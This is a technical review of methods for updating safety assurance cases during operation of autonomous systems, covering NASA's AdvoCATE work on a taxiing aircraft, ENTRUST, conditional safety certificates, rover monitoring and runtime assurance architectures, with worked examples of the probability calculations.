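The most obvious indicator for the taxiing aircraft is "at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations", which restates the target level of safety. A fleet that makes 1,000 taxi operations a day would need almost three years to reach a million, and if its true overrun rate were double the target, it would still pass about 41% of the time.

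Indicators for individual barriers give earlier warnings because barriers fail more often than aircraft leave the runway. One barrier in the example, perception failover, disengages the neural network when the aircraft has strayed too far from the line. Its indicator counts failed disengagements.

When operators relax this barrier so that it acts later, Denney and Pai insist that the metric keep its original definition. A disengagement that comes too late by the approved standard still counts as a failure, even if it meets the new setting. This rule is sensible because changing the definition along with the setting would hide the drift in the data.

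Denney and Pai also want to keep the indicators and the argument consistent. They use one operation to extract the indicators from an argument and another to build a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. Building a skeleton from a set of indicators and then extracting its indicators should return the same set. Extracting the indicators from an argument and then building from them should return only a skeleton of that argument, because the full argument may contain reasoning that nobody can measure. They only outline this idea, and they leave out changes to the safeguards themselves, such as replacing a barrier.

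### Rules and colours in the argument

Conditional evidence needs a condition that software can check. In AdvoCATE, an engineer writes the condition as a short rule and attaches it to an item of evidence. Denney and colleagues give two examples:

- `%x% != null for 3` means that signal x has arrived in each of the last three time steps.
- `%non_conf% < 20` means that a score from an anomaly detector is below 20. The detector checks the inputs to a learned controller on an underwater vehicle.

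The monitored data determine the colour of the evidence, which is green for very high or full confidence, orange for uncertainty, and red for very low or no confidence. The colours then pass up the argument to the claims the evidence supports. For a claim that needs all of its sub-claims, Denney and colleagues offer a strict rule and a permissive rule for marking it red.

| Colours of the sub-claims | Claim under the strict rule | Claim under the permissive rule |
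|---|---|---|
| All green | Green | Green |
| Orange, or orange and green | Orange | Orange |
| All red, or red and orange | Red | Red |
| Red and green, with or without orange | Red | No colour defined |

The last row shows a gap in the permissive rule. The rule turns a claim red only if none of the other sub-claims is green, but it doesn't allow orange if any sub-claim is red. Suppose the claim that the aircraft stays on the runway rests on perception failover and emergency braking. If the first is red and the second is green, the rule assigns no color. Orange would be a natural choice, but it would understate the problem if the argument needs both.

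The strict rule fits the logic of such a claim better, but it produces false alarms. If a claim depends on 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one indicator, and therefore the claim, will be red 64% of the time. Engineers who see a red claim most days will probably stop paying attention to it.

Green can also mislead. If ten independent sub-claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A display that shows 95% as green will still show the parent claim as green. Denney and colleagues list confidence intervals, a continuous range of colours and formal theories of belief as possible replacements for the three colours.

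### Updating a barrier's probability

The colours show which claims have problems but not how much the risk has changed. Denney and Pai use the bow-tie diagram to assess the change in risk. In their scenario, an aircraft taxis at dusk on a wet runway with low visibility and no crosswind. The two threats that can push it too far from the centreline are a controller malfunction and runway markings that the camera cannot see. Perception failover is one of the barriers meant to prevent this, and emergency braking is the last barrier before the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

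In the example, perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests before deployment. Denney and Pai represent what the engineers know about it by a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) behaves roughly like a record of a successes and b failures, and its mean is

a ÷ (a + b).

The starting point, called the prior, is therefore Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 24/32 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.075. The mean is the barrier's estimated integrity, its probability of working when needed.

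Denney and Pai set the barrier's indicator by adding one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.825, and requiring performance at least that good. They express this as at most 2 failures in 10 operations. But 8 successes in 10 is only 0.80, so meeting the 0.825 standard would take at least 9. Ten operations are also too few for a reliable test. With a limit of 2 failures, a barrier that still worked 75% of the time would fail the test 47% of the time, and one that had fallen to 60% would pass it 17% of the time.

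After deployment, operators relax the barrier, and it fails 4 times in 10 taxi operations. Bayes' theorem gives the updated distribution, called the posterior, which here just means adding the new counts to the old:

Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30/42 = 0.714.

This method can raise or lower an estimated event rate. An earlier version in the 2023 talk could only raise it, when the event happened more often than expected. That errs on the safe side but pushes the estimate upwards even if the true rate hasn't changed.

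Adding the counts assumes that the barrier has the same probability of working throughout. In the example, somebody changed the barrier after the 32 tests, so only the 10 operations were carried out under the new setting. Including the old tests makes the estimate adjust slowly to the change. If the relaxed barrier worked only half the time, the estimate would typically take about 128 operations to fall to 0.55. Retraining causes the same problem wherever a barrier depends on the retrained network, and engineers would have to decide how much of the old record still applies.

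### From the barrier to the accident

Denney and Pai also update the probability of the threat. Before deployment, they put the chance that the markings are obscured at 5% per operation and represent it by Beta(10, 190). They infer from the 4 barrier failures that the markings were obscured 4 times, since the barrier could fail only when it was needed. The posterior is Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 6.7%. They then recompute the probability of an overrun.

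In a second step, operators also relax emergency braking, and its integrity drops to about 0.96.

| | Approved | After 10 operations | After braking is also relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failover works | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Markings obscured | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Overruns per operation | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk category | Low | Low | Medium |

Denney and Pai compare the levels using the risk ratio, which is the current accident probability divided by the approved one. After the first change it is 2.39/1.60 = 1.49, so an overrun is about 49% more likely, although the risk category is still Low. Because the categories are broad, risk can drift for some time before the category changes. Denney and Pai suggest fitting a line to successive risk ratios so that engineers can see a steady rise before then.

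The paper gives a risk ratio of about 10 for the second change, but that is the increase from the previous step. Its own definition uses the approved baseline, which makes the ratio 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ = 15. This matters for drift because ratios measured from the previous step could each look small while the total risk kept growing.

They conclude that the unchanged category suggests the first relaxation may be acceptably safe. But 4 failures in 10 operations breach the barrier's limit of 2, so its indicator would be red. If that indicator set the colour of the barrier's claim, the strict rule would turn the claim about overruns red too. The same 10 operations would then give an engineer both a red argument and a Low risk category, and the method does not specify which should determine whether flights continue.

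The example also mixes practical drift with a change in the environment. Along the path that starts with obscured markings, the barrier's chance of failing rose from 0.25 to 0.286, a factor of 1.14, while the chance of obscured markings rose by a factor of 1.33. Most of the increase in risk therefore comes from the threat rather than the relaxed barrier. Engineers who saw only the ratio of 1.49 might tighten the barrier again and expect most of the increase to go away.

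### Six successes that may not have happened

The count of successes has a problem too. To update the barrier, Denney and Pai count it as needed in all ten operations, with six successes and four failures. To update the threat, they count the markings as obscured only four times. If the markings were visible in the other six operations, those operations did not test the barrier against that threat and should not count as successes against it.

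If there were only 4 demands, the barrier failed every time. The posterior is then Beta(24, 12), with a mean of 24/36 = 0.667 instead of 0.714.

Alternatively, the markings may have been obscured in all ten operations. The six successes would then be real, but the threat would be much more common than Denney and Pai estimate. Its posterior would be Beta(20, 190), with a mean of 9.5%.

| Times the markings were obscured | Barrier works | Markings obscured | Increase along this path |
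|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for the threat, 10 for the barrier (as published) | 0.714 | 6.7% | 1.52 times |
| 4 for both | 0.667 | 6.7% | 1.78 times |
| 10 for both | 0.714 | 9.5% | 2.18 times |

The last column multiplies the increase in the threat by the increase in the barrier's chance of failing. Using the same number of demands throughout, anywhere between 4 and 10, gives a result between 1.78 and 2.18. The published calculation gives a smaller increase because it uses the more favourable count each time. The other threat adds little to the total, so the overall risk ratio would be roughly 1.7 to 2.1 instead of 1.49.

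The mistake is in an illustration, and the updating formula still works with the right counts. But it would be easy to repeat in service. Denney and Pai define successes as the number of taxi operations in the given conditions minus the number of failures, so the software would count an uneventful operation as a success even if the barrier was not needed. To avoid this, the aircraft has to record when the barrier was needed as well as when it failed.

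In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe what such a record might look like for a monitor that can allow or overrule a vehicle's planned action. They count each decision by the monitor, not each sensor reading, and compare it with the decision the monitor should have made. The correct decision is hard to establish after an intervention. If a car brakes and no crash follows, braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked.

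### A baseline above its own target

In Denney and Pai's example, the approved baseline, with no barriers relaxed, is 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ overruns per operation, which is 16 times their sample target of 10⁻⁶.

The target applies to all taxi operations, but the baseline covers only those at dusk on a wet runway with low visibility. Denney and Pai suggest that if 10% of operations take place in these conditions, the limit for them becomes one overrun in 100,000. The baseline exceeds that limit too. The adjusted limit is also generous, since 10% of operations at that rate would use up the whole target and leave no allowance for overruns in the other 90%.

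Denney and Pai avoid the conflict by assuming that the Low category meets the target, so their example treats Low as acceptable and Medium as a violation. The mismatch would disappear with different sample numbers, but it shows that the choice between a number and a category can decide the outcome. In the 2023 talk, Denney and colleagues recommend stopping operations when the accident probability rises above the target. This aircraft would be over the limit from its first day if judged by the number, but would have to stop only after the second relaxation if judged by the category.

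Below the target, the recommended response depends on what changed:

- If the threats and barriers perform as expected but accidents become more likely, the design is incomplete, which suggests that something is missing from the model.
- If a threat becomes more common and the barriers have not changed, engineers can improve the barriers or accept the risk.
- If only some barriers underperform, engineers can improve those, or keep the good ones as they are and divide the safety target differently.

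The first case needs a separate count of accidents or near misses, because an accident probability calculated only from the listed threats and barriers can't rise unless one of them changes.

### Was the argument invalid from the start?

These revisions also face the traditional objection to updating a case in operation, that the argument must have been invalid from the start. Denney and colleagues answer that the case has a second purpose after approval, which is to confirm from operational data that the system's risk stays at or below the approved level. Such an update usually changes a probability attached to a claim but not the reasoning.

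This answer works well for perception failover. If the barrier still had a 75% chance of working on each demand, the chance of at least 4 failures in 10 demands would be about 22%. An engineer who wrote 0.75 in the original case and later revised it to 0.714 did not necessarily make a mistake.

For the obscured markings, however, the data conflict strongly with the assumed rate of 5%. At that rate, the chance of seeing obscured markings in at least 4 of 10 operations would be about 1 in 1,000. The assumption was probably wrong for these conditions, which would make the objection correct, or the conditions have changed since. The revised estimate is still only 6.7% because the prior carries as much weight as 200 earlier operations. Engineers should look for the cause of the conflict before they average the new data with the old.

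Strigini (2023) instead admits from the outset that any safety argument may be flawed. He uses a more conservative probability of an accident per mission than the one the argument claims to have proved, and this probability falls as the system operates safely. On this view, the original case was uncertain rather than invalid, and experience was always going to change it.

### Rare events and conservative Bayesian inference

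Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt numbers for events as rare as runway overruns. In the 2023 talk, the group described the goal of its risk model as "insight, not numbers". Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, argues that probabilities are still necessary, rejecting the advice to skip them and just invest in good design and testing.

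The choice of prior can matter more than the data. Suppose a fleet completes 100,000 operations without an overrun. With a prior equivalent to one earlier overrun and one earlier safe operation, the estimated rate is about 10⁻⁵. If the prior instead counts only a hundredth of an overrun, the same record gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times lower. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly warns that, with few or no failures, the extra assumptions in a full prior can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

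In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

For example (the numbers are invented), an assessor is 90% confident before deployment that the overrun rate is at most 10⁻⁶, and has no firm view about the other 10%. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n operations without an overrun, that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁶ and the 10% just above 10⁻⁵. A rate there is bad enough to make the claim false, but low enough that a clean record would not be surprising. The result is

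confidence = 0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ].

| Operations without an overrun | Confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% |
| 100,000 | 95.7% |
| 300,000 | 99.3% |

The first 10,000 operations add less than one percentage point of confidence, so the assessor cannot base a strong claim on a short clean record. Under these beliefs, a single overrun would reduce the confidence to zero, because the worst prior could put the 90% on a rate of exactly zero, which the overrun would rule out. An assessor who expects occasional accidents therefore also has to justify a lower limit on the rate.

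*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a related problem, finding the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly given its past successes and failures. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and assigns a probability to each. As the intervals become finer and their probabilities approach those of a beta distribution, the result approaches the one from ordinary Bayesian updating with that distribution. Denney and Pai's calculation is therefore the limiting case in which the assessor specifies the whole distribution.

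The method is conservative only in its choice of prior. Salako and Muhammad describe this conservatism as relative, because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. In using the method, they also assume that failures are independent of each other, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. Failures on a real runway might not be independent, since faded paint could defeat the same safeguard on every visit.

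Missing detail in the data is a further weakness. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The record of Denney and Pai's ten operations has a similar gap, since it shows how often the barrier failed but not how often it was needed.

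The paper also surveys extensions of the method to systems that change. One uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption is false for practical drift, where operators have made the system less safe by loosening a safeguard. It may hold for a retrained network, but tests need to confirm it. For example, Fremont and colleagues' taxiing network got worse overall after extra training on images of the runway intersection.

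As of 2024, Denney and Pai had not yet explored conservative Bayesian inference for their framework. They see the risk ratio as a step towards avoiding the doubts about rare events. The ratio helps when every estimate is wrong by the same factor, because the factor cancels. It doesn't help if, after a change, two barriers fail together more often than the model assumes. It also doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable, since a 49% increase could push a risk just under the target over it but leave a much lower risk within it.

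### What NASA has built

The example uses illustrative numbers rather than flight data. The software exists in preliminary form. By 2024, AdvoCATE could import real-time data from simulations or sensors, calculate metrics over many runs, and trace each indicator to the events, barriers, claims and assumptions it concerns. It showed the indicators in a table that turned green or red, with charts and ranked lists of hazards and barriers.

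The prototype used only the mean of each distribution. Denney and Pai planned to carry the uncertainty through to the accident probability, which would make a large difference here. For Beta(30, 12), the range within two standard deviations of the mean is 0.58 to 0.85, which includes the original 0.75. The chance that the barrier fails could be anywhere from 15% to 42%, so the engineers could not be sure from this evidence alone that the barrier had got worse.

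Denney and Pai had also not yet combined the risk across all operating conditions, and the tool could not yet identify which safeguards operators could safely relax. They planned to add both, and to fit the method into the safety management systems that aviation organisations already run.

NASA tried some of the monitoring on Troupe, a project to build a group of rovers that map their surroundings together. Sljivo and colleagues used a bow-tie diagram for the hazard that a rover gets its own position wrong. They initially estimated that each of two safeguards would stop 99% of large position errors before they reached the filter that smooths the sensor readings. They derived requirements from the safeguards and generated monitors for one rover, then moved the rover on and off a table while the monitors ran. The monitors detected implausible jumps in position, and the ground control display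 showed the results. Sljivo and colleagues left feeding the data back into the assurance case for future work and did not give a revised figure for the 99%.

As the project came to an end, *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* (Brat, 2025) summarised the tools that NASA Ames had developed for autonomous systems. These include a "dynamic dashboard" for AdvoCATE and an extension for using safety cases in operation. Brat lists Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration, DARPA and NASA's ACERO project among AdvoCATE's users, but does not say whether any of them used the dynamic features. ACERO develops drone operations for fighting wildfires, an application that Denney and colleagues had proposed in their 2023 talk. Its first field evaluation with live drone flights took place in spring 2025 (*Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System*).

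NASA does not appear to have published further results on the dynamic version in 2026, or an example of engineers using AdvoCATE to revise a safety case after real missions.

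## Arguments that software rebuilds or selects during operation

Denney and Pai's method updates the numbers in a safety case between missions, but people still write the argument. In some other designs, software completes the argument or chooses between prepared versions of it while the system runs.

### ENTRUST fills in the blanks

ENTRUST is a method for building self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings when conditions change, along with an assurance case for it. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe the method, and the journal version of the paper came out in 2018. One of the team was Habli, who had helped to propose dynamic safety cases in 2015. Engineers write most of the argument before deployment and leave blanks for evidence that will exist only once the system is running. The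 software then repeats a loop:

1. It reads the sensors and updates a mathematical model of the system.
2. It runs PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, on every available configuration. PRISM calculates probabilities and averages directly from the model, so it does not need sample runs.
3. It selects the cheapest configuration that meets the requirements and plans the steps for changing over to it.
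4. It makes the change and puts PRISM's results into the blanks in the argument.

Calinescu and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property, such as salinity. The vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 m it travels, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. Of the configurations that meet both requirements, the software picks the one with the best trade-off between energy use and speed. If it finds none within 2 seconds, the vehicle must stop.

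In one test, the vehicle travels at 2.8 m per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking 4 measurements per second. Sensor 3 then drops to 1 measurement per second, so the two sensors together take 5 per second. The vehicle covers 10 m in 3.57 seconds, and in that time the sensors take about 18 measurements, which is too few even if all are accurate. Calinescu and colleagues calculate that only 13 would count.

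PRISM checks 147 alternatives (7 combinations of sensors at 21 speeds). The best one turns sensor 3 off, turns on sensor 1, which takes 5 measurements per second, and raises the speed to 3.2 m per second. The vehicle now covers 10 m in 3.125 seconds. Sensor 1 uses 3 joules per measurement and sensor 2 uses 2.4, so

measurements = (5 + 4) × 3.125 ≈ 28

energy = (5 × 3 + 4 × 2.4) × 3.125 ≈ 77 joules,

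plus at most 19 joules for switching sensors on and off. The energy is within the limit, and the vehicle meets the measurement requirement if at least 71% of the measurements are accurate enough. PRISM's model includes each sensor's accuracy at the chosen speed, and its result fills the blank under the claim that this configuration meets the requirement.

The engineers can fill in the evidence for the stopping rule before deployment. They used another model checker, UPPAAL, to show that the controller always selects zero speed if its analysis takes more than 2 seconds, whatever the configuration.

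The measurement claim is stronger than the property PRISM checks, because the requirement covers every 10 m stretch and PRISM calculates an average. In the model, measurements arrive at random, so a vehicle that averages exactly 20 accurate measurements per 10 m would take fewer than 20 on about 47% of stretches. The argument would still show the requirement as met.

### Currency trading and the cost of checking

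The second application is a prototype based on a European broker's currency-trading system. It combines six services, including market data, price analysis and ordering, and has two interchangeable versions of each, which gives 64 configurations. A run through the system must have at least a 90% chance of completing, and the services may take at most 5 seconds in total.

When the reliability of one market-data service fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the software replaced that service with a more reliable one. This left enough margin to switch another service to a faster but slightly less reliable version. If the software can't find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds, it skips the order so that the system does not trade on stale data.

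Checking the controllers before deployment took several minutes per property, and at most 12. During operation, checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system, which leaves little spare time under the 2-second rule. Five versions of each service would give 15,625 configurations, which could take almost 8 minutes to check at up to 30 milliseconds each. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations and expect faster model-checking methods to raise that number.

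The software made the right choice in every scenario the researchers tried, including random tests with up to six sensors. The evidence that the arguments were valid is weaker, because the researchers assessed the arguments themselves and all the faults were simulated. They acknowledge that ENTRUST would need industrial evidence before anyone took it to a regulator. Still, after an accident, an investigator could use the stored arguments to see why the vehicle had turned off sensor 3 and sped up. Operators could also review the argument for a major change before allowing it.

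### Certificates with conditions

ENTRUST suits a system whose engineers know all the parts in advance. But a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers may be connected for the first time in a field. The German institute Fraunhofer IESE argues in *ConSerts* that a final safety case for such combinations is virtually impossible to write at design time, and it proposes the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, to address this. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes an earlier proposal by Rushby to carry out part of certification at run time.

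In *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015), each certificate lists several guarantees, ranked from best to worst. A guarantee may depend on demands, which are safety properties that another machine must guarantee, and on runtime evidence, such as a temperature or a position. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument for every guarantee at design time. In operation, the software only has to find the best guarantee whose conditions are all true.

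In their example, the baler takes over the tractor's speed and steering. The strongest guarantee allows full automation everywhere. A weaker one allows it only in areas where fewer bystanders could be hurt if the tractor moved unexpectedly, such as those away from housing. The last guarantee has no conditions but allows very little, and it rules out automatic steering. They assume the manufacturers have agreed that the baler's maker is responsible for the safety of the whole combination, although its engineers may never have seen the tractor.

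Suppose, as an invented example, that one truck follows another at 25 m per second (90 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². Its certificate has three variants:

| Variant | The leader guarantees | The follower checks | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close following | It brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and sends a warning by radio | Radio works, road is dry | At least 10 m |
| Independent following | Nothing | Radar works, road is dry | At least 40 m |
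| Default | Nothing | Nothing | None; the driver takes over |

The radio warning lets the follower start braking 0.2 seconds after the leader. Since both then brake equally hard, the gap shrinks only by the distance the follower travels during the delay, which is 25 m/s × 0.2 s = 5 m, so a gap of 10 m is enough.

Without the leader's guarantee, the follower has to allow for harder braking, say 8 m/s², and for a radar that takes 0.5 seconds to react. The gap it needs is its reaction distance plus the difference between the two braking distances:

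25 × 0.5 + 25² ÷ (2 × 5) − 25² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 36 m.

The leader evaluates its own certificate first and reports to the follower which guarantee it can give. If the radio is working and the road is dry, the follower selects close following. If the radio then fails, the software selects independent following.

But the follower is still only 10 m behind. If it drives 2 m per second slower than the leader, it needs 15 seconds to open the gap to 40 m. Neither automated variant covers that time, so switching between variants can be unsafe even if each one is safe on its own. The engineers would have to prepare another variant for the changeover, perhaps one in which the leader keeps to its braking limit for 15 seconds after contact is lost.

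In *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (2019), Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues criticise the certificates for using only yes-or-no conditions. If a sensor is 90% sure that the road is dry, the certificate has to treat the road as either dry or not dry. Their alternative uses a Bayesian network to estimate which of six states the following vehicle is in, and each state has a prepared action. For example, if the vehicle is too close, it slows down. If it can't verify its distance or speed limit, it stops relying on the other vehicle and uses its own sensors. Kabir and colleagues assume that engineers can foresee every possible state at design time, so their method handles uncertainty about the current state but not a state missing from the list.

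Checking even a simple condition such as "the road is dry" may depend on complicated perception software. Adler's Fraunhofer IESE talk abstract, *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to certify that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough. The certificates also need industry-wide standard definitions, because the follower can use a braking guarantee only if both manufacturers mean the same thing by it. Schneider and colleagues call their version "embryonic".

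### Linking the argument to live data

NASA's ground control framework automates more of the work of building monitors. For Troupe, the rover project, Sljivo and colleagues wrote safety requirements in a restricted form of English, and a tool translated them into formal logic. Other tools then generated the monitors that fed the ground control display.

One requirement was that the rover's position signal recover to at least "low" quality within a second of becoming critical. In the table test, the signal broke this rule only during startup. The count of implausible jumps in position is useful to an operator but not enough to check the estimated 99% success rate of each safeguard. A safeguard that detected 99 errors would have a success rate of 99% if it missed one other error, but 83% if it missed 20. To count the misses, the team would need a second, more reliable measurement of the rover's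 position.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious plan, the Continuous Assurance Framework, which would keep one argument up to date before deployment, during operation and after changes to the system. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes a first threshold and halts when it passes a second.

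So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the part used before deployment. Whenever an engineer saves a file of properties, their software reruns PRISM and rebuilds the argument in a format that AdvoCATE can read. Engineers manually link the results from a second model checker and add notes to mark claims that will need data from operation.

| Link | NASA's ground control framework | Continuous Assurance Framework |
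|---|---|---|
| From model checking to the argument | Not covered | Automatic for PRISM, manual for the other model checker |
| From the safety case to monitors | Tried on one rover | Proposed |
| From monitors back to the argument | Future work | Proposed |
| From system changes to the argument | Not covered | Proposed |

In the proposed parts of the design, a claim would reopen if a monitored assumption failed or if confidence in the claim fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then prioritise evidence for replacement by its cost and its importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues make their own comparison of the design with principles published jointly by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators.

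Automatic rebuilding prevents copying errors, but it also carries a badly written property straight into the argument. One of the robot's properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, in which the robot moves slowly. Its formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (radiation = warning and mode = Caution)].

F means "at some point", so the formula requires only that the robot is certain to be, at least once, in Caution mode during warning-level radiation. A controller that responded to the first warning and ignored the second could pass. The mistake may be harmless here, because the other model checker tests whether each radiation reading leads to the right speed. But if the robot's software changed, rerunning PRISM would repeat the inadequate test and attach the new result to the claim.

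### Asking what would defeat each claim

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety Arguments*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the safety argument to choose what to monitor. Engineers go through its claims, evidence and assumptions and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each one. They write down what evidence would show that this had happened, how to collect it, and how much of it should trigger a response.

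The example is a self-driving car with a machine-learned object detector:

| Claim | What would defeat it | Monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Rate per 1,000 miles more than 10% above the test rate |
| The tests cover the operating conditions | The car meets different conditions | Light, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range used in testing |
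| The test vehicle represents the real one | Somebody modifies the car | Vehicle change reports | Notice of a modification |
| The detector's development was sound | Different software is running | Software version | A version that nobody has approved |

A trigger prompts people to review every part of the argument that depends on the monitored condition and decide whether the problem is real. If the car has a second way to detect pedestrians, they may be able to argue that the risk is still acceptable, and they record that reasoning in the case. Otherwise they might lower the car's top speed, keep it out of certain conditions or take the fleet off the road until they fix the problem.

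Hawkins and Ryan Conmy explain where a threshold in this method comes from, which Habli did not do in his slides on dynamic safety cases. They chose 10% because the detector had performed comfortably better in testing than required, so the trigger goes off while the car still meets the requirement.

The choice of exposure matters as much. Suppose the detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing (an invented rate). The trigger is then 2.2, so 3 or more misses in any 1,000-mile period would set it off. A detector that performed as it did in testing would reach 3 by chance in about 32% of such periods. Over a million miles, the trigger would be 2,200 misses against an expected 2,000. False alarms would almost disappear, but a real decline would take longer to detect.

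Misses are also difficult to count, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not record the failure. The operator would need another sensor or people to review recordings. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy presented only a simplified example. They left trials by independent engineers and any test of whether the monitors work in service to future work.

### Where learning comes in

The car's object detector is the only component in these examples that the researchers describe as learned, and nothing in the example suggests that it learns while driving. ENTRUST updates its estimates of sensor rates during operation, but its model structure and controller rules stay the same.

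Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's version check would catch an unapproved retrained detector, but not online learning, which changes the network's weights without changing the version number. The monitor for missed pedestrians might eventually reveal the effect of those changes.

In the trading system, ENTRUST could fail to detect that retraining had made a service worse. One of the system's services predicts price movements, and a supplier could build such a service with machine learning. ENTRUST's model describes each service only by its price, response time and chance of completing a request. If retraining made the predictions worse but left these properties unchanged, the software would rebuild the same argument.

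With conditional certificates, the issuer has to deal with the problem. If the leading truck's manufacturer retrains its braking software, somebody has to check the guarantee again before the truck offers it to others, because the following truck relies on the certificate and has no access to the evidence behind it.

### A hazard nobody listed

ENTRUST's template contains a claim that engineers have identified the relevant ways the system can fail. The method relies on ordinary safety analysis to support that claim and assumes that the requirements are complete.

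Suppose a fishing net traps the underwater vehicle while its motors run at the setting for 3.2 m per second. The controller monitors only the measurement rate, which is still nine per second. PRISM takes the speed from the chosen configuration, so it still calculates about 28 measurements per 10 m, and the argument remains complete and up to date even though the vehicle isn't moving.

The two trucks have a similar weakness. If cargo falls off the leader, the leader doesn't brake, so it breaks no guarantee and sends no warning, and all the conditions for close following still hold. If the cargo stops almost immediately, the follower reaches it in about 0.4 seconds.

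A conventional safety case would also have missed both hazards. An automatic one adds the danger that people may trust it more because its evidence is only seconds old.

However, these designs can handle some causes that nobody listed. ENTRUST's controller measures a sensor's rate directly, so it would search for a better configuration whether seaweed, a failing battery or a software fault had slowed the sensor. The software misses an unlisted cause only when that cause affects nothing the software measures. An independent speed sensor could detect the trapped vehicle, but an engineer would first have to think of adding one and write a requirement that uses it.

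Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include incident reports among their monitors, and Abeywickrama and colleagues propose collecting them after deployment. These reports can reveal a new hazard, but usually only after an accident or a near miss. A person then has to add the hazard to the analysis, choose a safeguard and find evidence that it works before the software has anything new to check.

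## What aviation and military certifiers accept

The designs described so far all change some part of an assurance case as data arrive. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer in DARPA's program, tried to make such changes unnecessary. Its engineers put the neural network inside a runtime assurance architecture, in which a trusted monitor switches control to a simpler trusted function when the network misbehaves. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the fallback function, so it can stay the same even if the network behaves unexpectedly.

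This also fits how authorities already work. According to Collins Aerospace, civil certification requires engineers to specify and verify a component's behaviour completely before operation. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, but it may be possible for a monitor and a brake.

### Software with no surprises

Avionics companies normally assure flight software under a standard called DO-178C. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the standard's aim as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Engineers write tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the code the tests ran. They must account for any code that never ran, because it may do something nobody asked for.

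This check reveals very little about a neural network. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications on every image, so testing it on one image can run all the code without showing how the network will treat the next one. Engineers also can't trace the network's code to requirements, and Cofer did not think formal methods could make up for these problems yet.

Collins therefore accepted that the network might contain surprises and tried to keep them from affecting safety. Cofer lists four things a monitor can watch:

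- the network's inputs, to detect images of a kind it handles badly
- its internal signals, to detect patterns linked to poor performance or low confidence
- its outputs, to detect estimates that break a set limit or contradict each other
- the state of the whole system, such as the aircraft's position on the runway

Retraining the network that steers the aircraft can invalidate a monitor of its inputs or internal signals, but not a monitor that checks the aircraft's position against the runway edge, because that check doesn't depend on which network is steering.

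### The taxiing demonstration

Collins worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. In the first phase of the program, the team built its architecture around the learned component on Boeing's taxiing platform. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings from satellite navigation. Cofer prefers this estimate when it is available.
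- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings. It is the last resort, and it starts from the best estimate that the other two have produced.

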